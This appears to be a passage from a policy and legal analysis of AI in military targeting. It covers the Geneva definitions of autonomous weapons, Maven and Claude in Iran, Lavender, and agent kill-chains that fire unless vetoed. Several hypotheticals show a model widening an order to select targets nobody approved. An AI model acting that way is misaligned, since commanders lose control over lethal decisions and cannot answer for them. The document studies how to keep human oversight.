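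Timing also matters, because a person can read a list of target types that the model derives before launch, but not one that it revises in flight after jamming has cut the link. Delegates in Geneva debated a related problem on 1 September 2026, when they considered a measure requiring a human to authorise changes to a system's parameters. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Turkey was worried about systems that must finish a mission or defend themselves while communications are poor. It suggested that people could authorise the later use of a changed system, rather than approving every change beforehand. A requirement to authorise changes would plausibly cover a model that adds fuel trucks to its list halfway through a mission. It fits less well when the model derives the list for the first time, because there are no earlier target types to modify.

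### These tanks or any tanks

The exception in paragraph 25 applies only if people themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". In the United Nations transcript, the chair's example of such a group is a particular formation that the personnel have identified. The exception does not apply if people set only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

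Delegates had argued over this wording. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", since a "specific group" might let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. Mexico wanted to cut "group of", leaving "the specific target or targets". According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair said the existing order was deliberate, because "group of specific targets" would treat each member as an individual target and make the word "group" redundant. Under the chair's wording, a commander can choose a column of tanks without looking at every tank in it.

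Norway offered the clearest test, reading the phrase to mean a collection whose members share a place and time, such as a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. By that test, three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if the operator has chosen each one individually. That result, which Mexico's wording would have avoided, is odd because choosing three people one by one is more specific than choosing a convoy.

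All of these readings work well while the tanks stay together. Suppose a surveillance drone shows nine tanks on the east road, and the commander orders, "Attack the tanks on the east road." The armed drones need twenty minutes to get there, and in that time the nine tanks scatter into the woods and four tanks from another unit drive onto the road.

If a surveillance drone has continuously tracked all nine tanks, the armed drones can attack them wherever they have gone. This still fits the chair's understanding, because the commander determined the group and the system only kept track of it. It fits Norway's reading less well, since the tanks are no longer in one place.

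Without tracking, the drones would reach thirteen tanks with no record of which ones belong to the commander's intended formation. Narrow software would attack anything it classified as a tank within some radius, so it would be attacking a category rather than a particular group. A language model might do better, since it could detect that fresh tracks lead from the road into the woods, or that the four tanks on the road have different markings. But the system itself would then be determining which tanks belong to the group. Under the chair's reading, the exception should no longer apply, even though the commander had a particular formation in mind at launch.

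A model that follows the aim of the order could go further. If the nine tanks are now driving away from the bridge and four new ones are heading towards it, attacking the four serves the commander's purpose better. The commander might be grateful, but nobody decided that those four tanks were the target.

In the same debate, Israel argued that the exact moment of attack matters less once people have determined the target, because they have already made the critical judgment. Singapore pointed out that people can only anticipate the circumstances of an attack, not determine them. Brazil still wanted to tie the exception to those circumstances. Singapore is right about the limits of foresight, but the example of the scattered column supports Brazil's position. The commander's choice was clear at launch, but twenty minutes later it no longer determined which tanks the drones should attack.

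Ordinary language can obscure whether an order covers particular vehicles or any that fit a description. On a conventional screen, a crew either clicks on a vehicle or ticks a type, so the software receives one or the other. But "the tanks on the east road" can mean the nine tanks there when the order is given or whatever tanks are there when the drones arrive. People usually resolve such ambiguities from context without noticing them. A model will resolve them too, possibly without anyone seeing which meaning it used. Engineers could reduce the risk by making the system attach the order to particular vehicles where it can, and break off or report back when it loses track of them.

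### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to people who plan or decide upon an attack. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. Sari notes that the rule is also customary international law and divides it into four parts:

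- gathering information about the target
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective (legal characterization)
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other steps were about (individuation).

The duty concerns the particular object under attack. Rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but that doesn't settle whether the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van, to use Sari's example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An international appeals chamber took a similar view in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, when it refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful.

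With the Harpy, people complete the legal characterization before launch. The drone gathers some of the information, checks the match and picks out the individual radar. The radar signal it checks is also the feature that defines the category, so there is little left to judge. The SPICE-type weapon does more, because the shapes it has learned only stand in for the legally relevant facts. Its reliability depends on how closely those shapes correspond to the facts.

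A model that interprets intent can take over the same three parts and some of the legal characterization. How much it takes over depends on which target types it derives. Tanks are military objectives by nature, so expanding "armour" into "tanks" involves very little legal judgment. A commercial fuel truck is a lawful target if the enemy is using it to supply the column, but not if it is taking diesel to a village. If the model expands "armour" to include whatever helps armour reach the bridge, it is choosing targets whose legal status depends on how they are being used. Earlier drafts of the Geneva elements would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which would have kept the commercial truck off the target list whether a person or the model proposed it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates that it regretted the removal of that limit.

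Countries set different standards for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no single threshold can work, because the right level depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. With a classifier, staff can turn their chosen standard into a minimum score, below which the weapon does not fire. A generative model that writes "this appears to be a tank" has no such setting unless engineers add one.

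Whether a machine may lawfully do any of this is disputed. The Red Cross holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Because nobody intervenes after activation, they must make that judgment when they activate the weapon, and it must cover every possible strike over the whole area and period. This is hard for a Harpy and close to impossible for a version of case B in which the model can add target types, because a commander can't assess strikes on kinds of objects that nobody has thought of yet.

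Sari disagrees with the Red Cross about activation. When a weapon chooses its own targets, there is no particular object to verify at launch, so people cannot complete the duty to verify then. If the law required people to make every legal determination, all autonomous weapons would be unlawful, and the Red Cross doesn't claim that. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that requires a human to perform each part of verification, so the question is whether the machine can perform its parts to the standard the law sets for people.

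Sari adds two conditions that weigh against reading this as permission for the most open version of case B. First, if people can feasibly do part of the verification, and with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to do it, other things being equal. Second, an operator should hand a task to a system only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for the result afterwards. A commander at headquarters can usually read a list of target types before launch, which takes very little time, but can't confirm which vehicle is under the trees once jamming has cut the video feed. By Sari's test, then, the drones may confirm the individual target, but a person should normally approve the list.

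Approving the list would still leave the question of civilian harm open. Attackers must weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of hitting a particular target, and Sari argues that they can't finish doing so until they know the target. The drones could send the decision and their sensor data back to a human, but this is slow and needs a working link. They could make the judgment themselves, but most experts think this is beyond current systems. Or they could break off an attack whenever civilians or civilian property are at risk. Bridges tend to have roads, traffic and houses around them, so drones following this last rule in case B would break off many of their attacks.

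### Swarms that take spoken orders

The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge is the public project most similar to case B. It follows Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of highly autonomous drones quickly, which missed a key goal, according to Defense One (2026). The orchestrator must combine data to coordinate the whole fleet in real time, NextGen Defense reports.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies. One tells five craft to take up a formation, which involves no target. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second order does not authorise an attack, but it also does not define "threat". If staff have loaded a list of threats, people have defined the term. Otherwise,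 the model has to classify objects such as an unarmed scout drone or a civilian lorry as threats or non-threats just to work out whether the condition has been met.

Bloomberg, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI's role was limited to translation and included no targeting authority. That limit is less clear when an order doesn't say what to target. Translating "craft three, turn left" into code involves no choice of target. But if the code has a field for target type, whatever fills that field when "stop the threat" is translated does some of the selecting. A model can therefore influence what the drones look for without having authority to approve a target. A translator that rejected any order without an explicit target type would avoid this, but would lose some of the ease that makes plain language attractive.

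The limits also concern one company's technology and do not appear in DIU's launch announcement. SpaceX and its AI company xAI are also competing, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026). Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

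A separate Pentagon experiment, Swarm Forge, shows how easily a description can obscure who selected a target. On 8 January 2026, one lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. An observer could not have told from the strikes whether a human or the lead drone had selected the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit", which, taken literally, means that the drone selected them. But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. In that case, the drones were carrying out a human selection.

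The guidance for the orchestrator requires the software to show operators when they can communicate with the vehicles and how autonomously the vehicles are behaving, so that nobody wrongly believes they are in control. Donovan, the general whose office is helping to run the challenge, also wants the human to understand "what the system is doing and why". For an order like the one in case B, the explanation would have to include the target types the system had derived.

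### Delegating to a captain

Donovan wants software that lets people work "the way they already command", and there is a serious argument for this. A colonel who tells a captain to keep enemy armour away from a bridge doesn't list the vehicles. Many armies train their officers to state the aim and leave the method open, because a subordinate on the spot can see things that the commander can't. The captain works out which vehicles matter and changes the plan when the column scatters. If a captain may do this, it seems arbitrary to forbid a model from doing it.

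The argument shows that open-ended orders are not wrong in themselves, but it is much weaker on whether a model can take the captain's place. Under the British military manual, Sari reports, anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack is responsible for precautions, from commanders-in-chief to soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. A captain who gains discretion over targets therefore also gains legal duties, and a court can try a captain who ignores them. A model can be given the same discretion, but it cannot take on those duties. The June 2026 draft of the Geneva elements stated that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". The commander stays responsible, possibly for a choice of target types that the commander never saw.

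Commanders are already responsible for weapons that pick their own targets, and a defender of the model could point to this. But a commander who launches a Harpy knows that its makers and operators limited it to signals in its library. The American delegation similarly argued in Geneva that automated controls have given effect to human judgments for decades. That is a fair description of a timer, a boundary or a library of radar signals, because people made the judgment and the machine applied it, but not of a target type that a model came up with.

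A captain and a model also differ in shared context, though this difference will probably be less lasting. The captain was at the briefing, knows that the colonel wants to cross the bridge tomorrow, and remembers that villagers have been evacuating in old army trucks. Perhaps nobody wrote any of this down. But staff could give a model every written order, map and rule of engagement, and it might use them better than an exhausted captain would. Better models and records could close much of this gap, but they wouldn't give the model legal duties.

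A captain and a model differ less than one might expect in their ability to ask questions. The captain can radio the colonel about the fuel trucks, and the model could send the same question. Jamming can cut off either of them, and armies value open-ended orders partly because subordinates can keep following them when they are cut off.

Armies already have subordinates explain to the commander, before setting out, how they intend to carry out an order, so that the commander can correct any misunderstanding. The US Army calls this a backbrief. In case B, the model could do the same by listing the target types it had derived, flagging any the commander hadn't mentioned, and stating what the drones would do if the column scattered. A commander who read the list and crossed out "fuel trucks" would have set the target category, and the drones would again be matching objects against a profile that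 a person had chosen.

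## Where a weapon system ends and decision support begins

A decision-support system informs or recommends decisions about the use of force but does not itself apply force. The American, Red Cross and Geneva definitions all exclude such systems, because each covers only systems that both select and engage targets. Headquarters usually separate recommending targets from attacking them, with software proposing targets and officers ordering the strikes. In case B, both happen inside one system, a few minutes apart. The model gives advice when it lists target types for a commander to check. Once the commander approves the list and the drones attack whatever matches it, the same model is working as part of a weapon.

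### Why the definitions stop at the weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made in general terms beforehand, such as "attack radars of these types". A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who makes the decision about a particular target. The output can be a description (these vehicles moved overnight), a forecast (the convoy will reach the river by noon) or a recommendation (strike this depot first).

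Suppose a weapon and a decision-support program at headquarters both mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The weapon attacks the bus unless something stops it. The program adds the bus to a list of targets, and it is attacked only if an officer accepts the entry and orders a strike. The two errors therefore require different safeguards. People can limit the weapon's target types, area and duration of operation in advance, and build in a way to switch it off. Protection against the program's error depends mainly on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

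The legal questions also differ. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before launch, and circumstances may change before the weapon strikes. An officer who uses decision support makes the assessment with a particular target in view, which raises the question of how far the officer may rely on the software. The same law on the conduct of hostilities governs both attacks, even if the decision-support software does not meet the definition of a weapon.

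Decision-support software escapes rules that apply only to autonomous weapons, such as the Pentagon's requirement for senior review. It may also escape the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far that duty covers such software. The Red Cross argues that it covers both software built into a weapon platform, as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use weapons, as a method.

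There are also practical reasons for the line. The Geneva expert group has a mandate to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, while armed forces also use decision support for supply, maintenance, wargames and forecasting conflicts. The group briefly tried a wider scope in 2024, then dropped the clause on support systems. When delegates returned to the wording in the final session, Australia said it understood that the text was not meant to cover software that only provides information to an autonomous weapon, according to a United Nations transcript.

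The label "decision support" may be too broad. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses intelligence processing and target nomination separately because each raises different problems. A program that sorts intercepted calls by language and one that proposes whom to kill both inform a decision, but the second leaves much less for a person to decide.

The distinction between a weapon system and decision support is least clear where software determines what its users see. Although officers can reject a bad suggestion, they can't judge what they aren't shown. If a program ranks 400 possible targets and the staff have time to review only the first 50, the program has in effect removed the other 350 from consideration without anyone deciding to spare them. Similarly, if a summary leaves out a report of children in a building, an officer who reads it has no reason to ask about the children.

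Some equipment can act as decision support in one mode and as an autonomous weapon in another. In manual mode, the American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects incoming threats, and a human operator decides whether to engage. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category often depends less on what it is than on its settings, its connections to weapons and the rules on who may authorise what. They mention experimental programmes in which decision-support software connects directly to fire control and can cue a weapon for the user. They also warn that an operator who passively approves every recommendation turns decision support into a de facto autonomous weapon.

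That last phrase is a useful warning, but it doesn't match the definitions. A system that cannot fire until someone presses a button needs human intervention, even if the person presses it every time without looking. Whether that approval is a real decision is a separate question from whether the system is an autonomous weapon.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The war on Iran is the best-documented case of a generative model in targeting work, but Claude's exact role is still not publicly known. Officials have confirmed the role of Maven, the Palantir software that contains Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI tools can do in seconds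 work that used to take hours or days. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Cooper also insisted that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

Most of what is known about Claude's role inside Maven comes from press reports. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested and ranked targets, but its account does not show which part of that work Claude did.

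According to Al-Monitor (2026), Claude lets people use Maven in ordinary language. On that account, an officer might type "which air-defence sites have moved since yesterday?" and Claude would turn the question into a search, while other software found and ranked the sites. This is a much smaller role than reading intelligence reports and composing the list, but the two accounts are compatible because the same model could do both.

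Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, though it grants that the idea had some basis. It describes Maven as the more important system, but argues that even Maven is not best understood as an "AI targeting system" because its effect depends on the organisation around it. This seems right as a caution about assigning credit and blame. It is less reassuring about oversight, because a component that only summarises reports can still mislead everyone who reads the summary.

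CSIS calls the 1,000 targets struck in the campaign's first 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how quickly people made decisions, because staff can prepare targets weeks ahead and many teams can work in parallel. Nor does the tenfold increase show how much Claude contributed, since Maven also provides a map, stores intelligence and passes work between offices.

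On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, which Klare cites, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether a model or a person proposed the building as a target, or whether an old database entry was never corrected. Anyone trying to prevent another such strike needs to know which of these happened.

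If officers ordered every strike, as Cooper maintains, Maven's use in Iran was case C, in which an officer approves a ranked list. Case C falls outside every definition of an autonomous weapon discussed so far. That would be true even if Claude had written the whole list without help, because the definitions depend on whether the system engages targets, not on how much it does to choose them.

Maven's use of Claude may not last. In April 2026, Al-Monitor reported that the arrangement was ending after the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's demand that its model not be used for fully automated strikes. Maven itself will continue. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, and that the military already uses it in every regional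 command.

### Lavender and the Israeli language model

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Israel had used a narrower program called Lavender to help select targets in its war in Gaza. Lavender was trained on data about known militants, then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those militants. Being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often, for instance, could raise a person's score. Staff set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

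Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. A check of a sample had suggested that it was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not the militants the army was looking for. One source recalled spending around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

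Two other Israeli programs reportedly worked alongside it. Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommends targets from combined intelligence, and a human formally authorises the strike. "Where's Daddy?" uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a target someone has already chosen arrives at a given place. Blanchard and Bruun single out Habsora as a system that could move towards automating targeting decisions in practice, because so little reportedly happens between a recommendation and a strike.

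The Israeli military has also built a language model, but much less is known about its use. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was training a model on a vast collection of intercepted Arabic calls and messages. The unit wanted a tool like ChatGPT that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. The reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it, and they reported no case of it selecting a target.

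Lavender and the language model would both count as decision support if people decide on each strike. They differ more in how a reviewer could check them. Lavender reduced the data about each person to one number, so a reviewer could sample names above the threshold and count the mistakes. An analyst can ask a language model almost anything, and the answer may run to several paragraphs. If the model mistranslates a joke in an intercepted call as a threat, the mistake may change an analyst's opinion of a man without producing an entry that a reviewer could count.

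That is a reason to expect new difficulties from generative models, but it does not mean the older software was safe. The most alarming figures reported so far, a 10% error rate and a 20-second check, concern a narrow scoring program. A law covering only generative models would not have applied to that program.

### From recommending actions to starting them

Some companies and officers want AI systems to do more than make recommendations. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would carry out actions as well as plan them. The company's paper *Agentic Warfare* argues that China's armed forces are already integrating AI and autonomy into their command, sensing and targeting networks, and that the United States risks entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset" if it adds faster tools to its old ways of working. Scale AI therefore calls for a new logic of command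 and for rules on how humans and machines fight together.

The argument about speed has merit. A side that needs an hour rather than a minute to connect a sighting to a weapon will often fire after the target has moved. But this supports automating the slow steps, which may be finding a free aircraft or retyping coordinates from one system into another, and not necessarily the decision to attack. The company making the argument also sells the products. Blanchard and Bruun cite the chatbot it advertised for choosing a munition to destroy a target, and The Intercept reported in 2024 that the advertisement showed the chatbot giving "worthless" advice on airstrikes.

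For an AI agent, "carrying out an action" can mean booking a satellite pass, moving an unarmed drone or sending an order to fire, and only the order to fire engages a target. Task & Purpose reports that David Deptula, the retired American general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. His standard is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

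The American military has reportedly revised its joint targeting doctrine with such systems in mind. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the new edition foresees AI starting actions under human control. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, software company SoftwareSeni's summary of the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved the edition in April without announcing it and has not released the text. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint publication has changed, since the service has updated its own targeting doctrine to match.

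It is hard to tell from SoftwareSeni's account what the revision permits. It describes a commander who monitors strikes that AI has initiated and can veto them, perhaps within seconds, but it also describes the same commander as supervising target *recommendations*. If a strike requires an order, the software is decision support. If a recommendation becomes a strike unless someone objects, the system is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive and would still need senior review even if doctrine changed.

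### Case D

Case D is the chain of agents whose attacks go ahead unless a human vetoes them. One version could work like this:

1. A report of rocket fire comes in, and one agent sends a surveillance drone to look.
2. Another agent reads the drone's video and nominates a truck as the launcher.
3. A planning agent finds a battery within range and chooses a guided rocket.
4. An agent writes the order to fire and shows it to a duty officer with a 30-second countdown.
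5. If the officer does nothing, the order goes to an unmanned launcher, which fires at the truck's coordinates.

Much of this chain is close to existing practice. Al-Monitor describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, evaluates the available weapons and presents a commander with options. Case D replaces those options with an order that takes effect by default.

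The rocket in case D is not an autonomous weapon, because it flies to given coordinates and does not select targets. The agents only read and write data, so they are not weapons. Whether case D is an autonomous weapon therefore depends on whether the rocket, launcher, network and agents count as one system.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS covered a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Earlier drafts had said "integrated combination", which could suggest that the parts must be physically joined in one machine. Mexico called "functionally integrated" crucial because it showed that they need not be. The United States wanted to change the phrase to "whose integrative functions enable the system to", which South Korea understood as a clarification.

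The adopted text replaces the old term with "operating together". The chair explained that delegations agreed on the purpose but could understand the old term differently, and that it could sound different in different languages. New Zealand had already said the important point was that the parts "operate together" to make identification, selection and engagement possible.

Case D probably qualifies under either wording, because the agents do all of the identifying and selecting. Without them, the launcher would have nothing to fire at until a person took over their work. Someone could argue that the agents are not functionally integrated with the launcher, since a human crew could still use it if every agent failed. Sari's military weather station is outside a missile system for much the same reason, but it does not identify or select targets.

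The combination meets the rest of paragraph 25 more clearly. It can identify, select and engage a target, and it can kill people. It can do this without human intervention, because it proceeds if the officer stays silent. The officer's chance to intervene does not count as intervention, and the American directive likewise classes supervised weapons as autonomous. The exception for targets that people have determined does not apply, since nobody chose the truck. Case D is therefore an autonomous weapon system, although no single part of it is one.

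Small changes to the design can reverse that result. The table applies the same reasoning to six versions of the chain.

| Version of the chain | Paragraph 25 | American directive |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher fires unless the officer vetoes the strike (case D) | Inside | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Code prevents the launcher from firing until the officer approves the target | Outside | Semi-autonomous |
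| The officer normally approves each target, but a setting can make 30 seconds of silence count as approval | Inside | Has an autonomous mode |
| Officers chose the particular trucks and the time of the strike that morning; agents track the trucks and pick the weapon | Outside, under the exception | Semi-autonomous |
| As in case D, but the order goes to a human gun crew | Probably outside | Neither category fits |
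| The chain stops at a ranked list for an officer | Outside | Not a weapon system |

A chain with a timer setting meets the definition even on days when nobody uses the setting, as did the armed drone with a menu setting.

The version in which officers choose the trucks that morning falls under the exception partly because they also set the time of engagement. A United Nations transcript records that in the final session the chair revised the draft so that the exception also requires people to set that time. The change was meant to deal with systems that lie dormant long after people have set their targets. Under that wording, a chain whose agents decide when to fire would lose the exception, although it would still be semi-autonomous under the American directive.

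The version with a gun crew falls into a gap between the definitions. The officer stays silent, the order reaches the crew, and soldiers load the gun and fire at the coordinates. The system cannot engage without them, so on a literal reading it is not an autonomous weapon. But no operator selected the target, so it doesn't meet the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon either. It is also a poor fit for decision support as Blanchard and Bruun describe it, in which a user interprets the output and makes the particular targeting decision, because the crew has only coordinates and an order.

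Artillery crews have always fired at things they can't see, but in this version no person further up the chain chose the target. If the army later replaced the crew with an automatic loader, the chain would meet the definition, even though it would choose targets in exactly the same way. A lawyer might avoid this result by arguing that the crew carries out the engagement without "operating the system", but it is unclear from the text whether that argument works.

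Agents make it harder to review a distributed weapon as a whole. A Patriot battery, an older distributed weapon, joins a radar, a computer and several launchers, but engineers built it as one system and reviewers could examine it as one. An agent can join a chain as soon as someone gives it an account and a list of functions it may call. A headquarters could therefore assemble case D from a rocket that passed its legal review years ago and agents acquired as office software, perhaps without anyone noticing that the combination needs its own review.

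### What a wider definition would take in

A definition that covers only the munition, and not the chain, leaves out the step where targets are chosen. In case D, testing the rocket would reveal nothing about which trucks the agents tend to select. The December 2025 draft asked states to limit an autonomous weapon's types of target and the duration, area and number of its engagements. Applying those limits to the chain could cap the number of strikes per hour or restrict the agents to military vehicles, but applying them to the rocket alone would achieve nothing, because a rocket makes one attack on one set of coordinates.

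The same argument applies to software that only makes recommendations. The draft asked states to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but only for autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun associate that bias mainly with decision support, which the draft left out. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools spread through ordinary office and mission systems, people may see them as normal and give up human consideration for speed.

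However, there are good reasons not to treat everything in the chain as a weapon. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes how AI could help resupply army artillery with ammunition and shorten the 72-hour process for planning daily air sorties. The resupply program would influence which targets the army could hit, because a battery can't fire without shells, so in an everyday sense it "operates together" with the guns. But calling it part of a lethal weapon would require officials to specify target types for a program that has none.

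Intelligence analysis raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ukraine's Delta platform helps its forces identify and engage targets, and its targeting models are now trained on real battlefield data, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. If a weapon were defined to include every component that contributes to a strike, much of a country's command network could count as one autonomous weapon as soon as a single drone on it could attack on its own. Governments would probably reject that definition or interpret it so loosely that it restrained nobody.

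Negotiators would face a similar problem. Blanchard and Bruun expect that a forum on autonomous weapons could either cover only the few decision-support systems that most resemble weapons or try to cover them all and become superficial. A separate forum for decision support would avoid this choice, but the two forums might write contradictory rules for systems that can be used as either autonomous weapons or decision support, such as the Patriot. A third option is to create no specific rules for decision support and hope that general principles on military AI cover it, though these would be less detailed. Blanchard and Bruun find a case for each option and leave the choice to governments.

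Reading "operating together" more narrowly in the text states have already adopted would avoid the worst results on both sides. A component would count if it does some of the identifying, selecting or engaging *and* its output can lead to an attack without a person having to act. The agents in case D meet both conditions. The weather station and the resupply program fail the first because they select nothing. Maven, as officials describe its use in Iran, fails the second.

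Czechia similarly argued in Geneva that states should look beyond a system's technical architecture to the functions that people and machines perform in a particular operation, partly so that missile defences would not be covered automatically. The narrower reading would still cover a missile defence that fires by itself, because it meets both conditions. It also does not solve the problem of the gun crew, who do have to act before anything happens.

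The definition also excludes the largest existing use of generative models in targeting. A model could find and rank every target and choose the weapons, and the system would still count as decision support if an officer had to press a button for each strike.

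## When human approval is a human decision

An officer who presses a button before each strike may be judging every target or only passing on a model's choice. The definitions of an autonomous weapon do not cover this difference, which falls under separate standards for the quality of human intervention.

### Three standards

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) states the principle that people, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of the relevant decisions about military operations, and therefore morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on, but it doesn't specify how much more control is enough.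 The paper cites Heather Roff and Richard Moyes among the researchers who recognised that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase requires.

Campaigners still use the term "meaningful human control". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates in Geneva that nobody can be meaningfully responsible or accountable for a weapon without such control over it.

The American directive instead requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who studies an area and then launches a Harpy has exercised judgment, even though they can't control which radar it dives at. The word "appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation, which makes sense for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile. But the standard is very hard to fail because it sets no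 minimum level of judgment.

In Geneva, the December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026, paragraph 36 of the draft report required human judgement and control and listed four measures for putting them into practice. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep that level of detail. According to a United Nations transcript, however, Turkey understood the references to "control and human judgment" as creating no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. The GGE's elements are not binding in any case, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

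Of these standards, only the campaigners' principle clearly applies to case C, the model-written list that an officer approves, because it concerns decisions about military operations rather than a type of weapon. The Geneva elements and the American standard cover only weapons, and a program that writes a list is not a weapon. The campaigners' principle also has the greatest need for a theory of when approval counts as a human decision.

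### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply that theory. They started from work on free will by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines, other people and the surrounding organisation, and derive two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

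They call the first condition tracking. The whole decision-making system, people included, must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the explosion. Being right on the day isn't enough. Borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they ask what would have happened if the facts had been different:

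- If there were children at the target, the system would report children.
- If there were no children, it would not report any.
- If the facts gave the commander a moral reason to change the plan, the system's behaviour would change too.

One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies. It got good results by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

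The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how, without anyone acting in bad faith, there can be no single person who meets both requirements. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

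On this account, meaningful control is necessary for decent conduct but doesn't guarantee it. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is culpable.

The account also doesn't require a human to approve each attack just before it happens. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, holds that this approval is always necessary. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control an attack from far away and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon.

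A commander who launches a Harpy, knowing its signal library and the area well, could therefore have more control than an officer in case C who approves forty entries in a few minutes. This offers only a narrow excuse for autonomous weapons, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition in any unstructured environment. The larger difficulty is that two people who accept the whole theory can still disagree about which moral reasons are "relevant", and therefore about whether a system passes.

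### What the officer needs in case C

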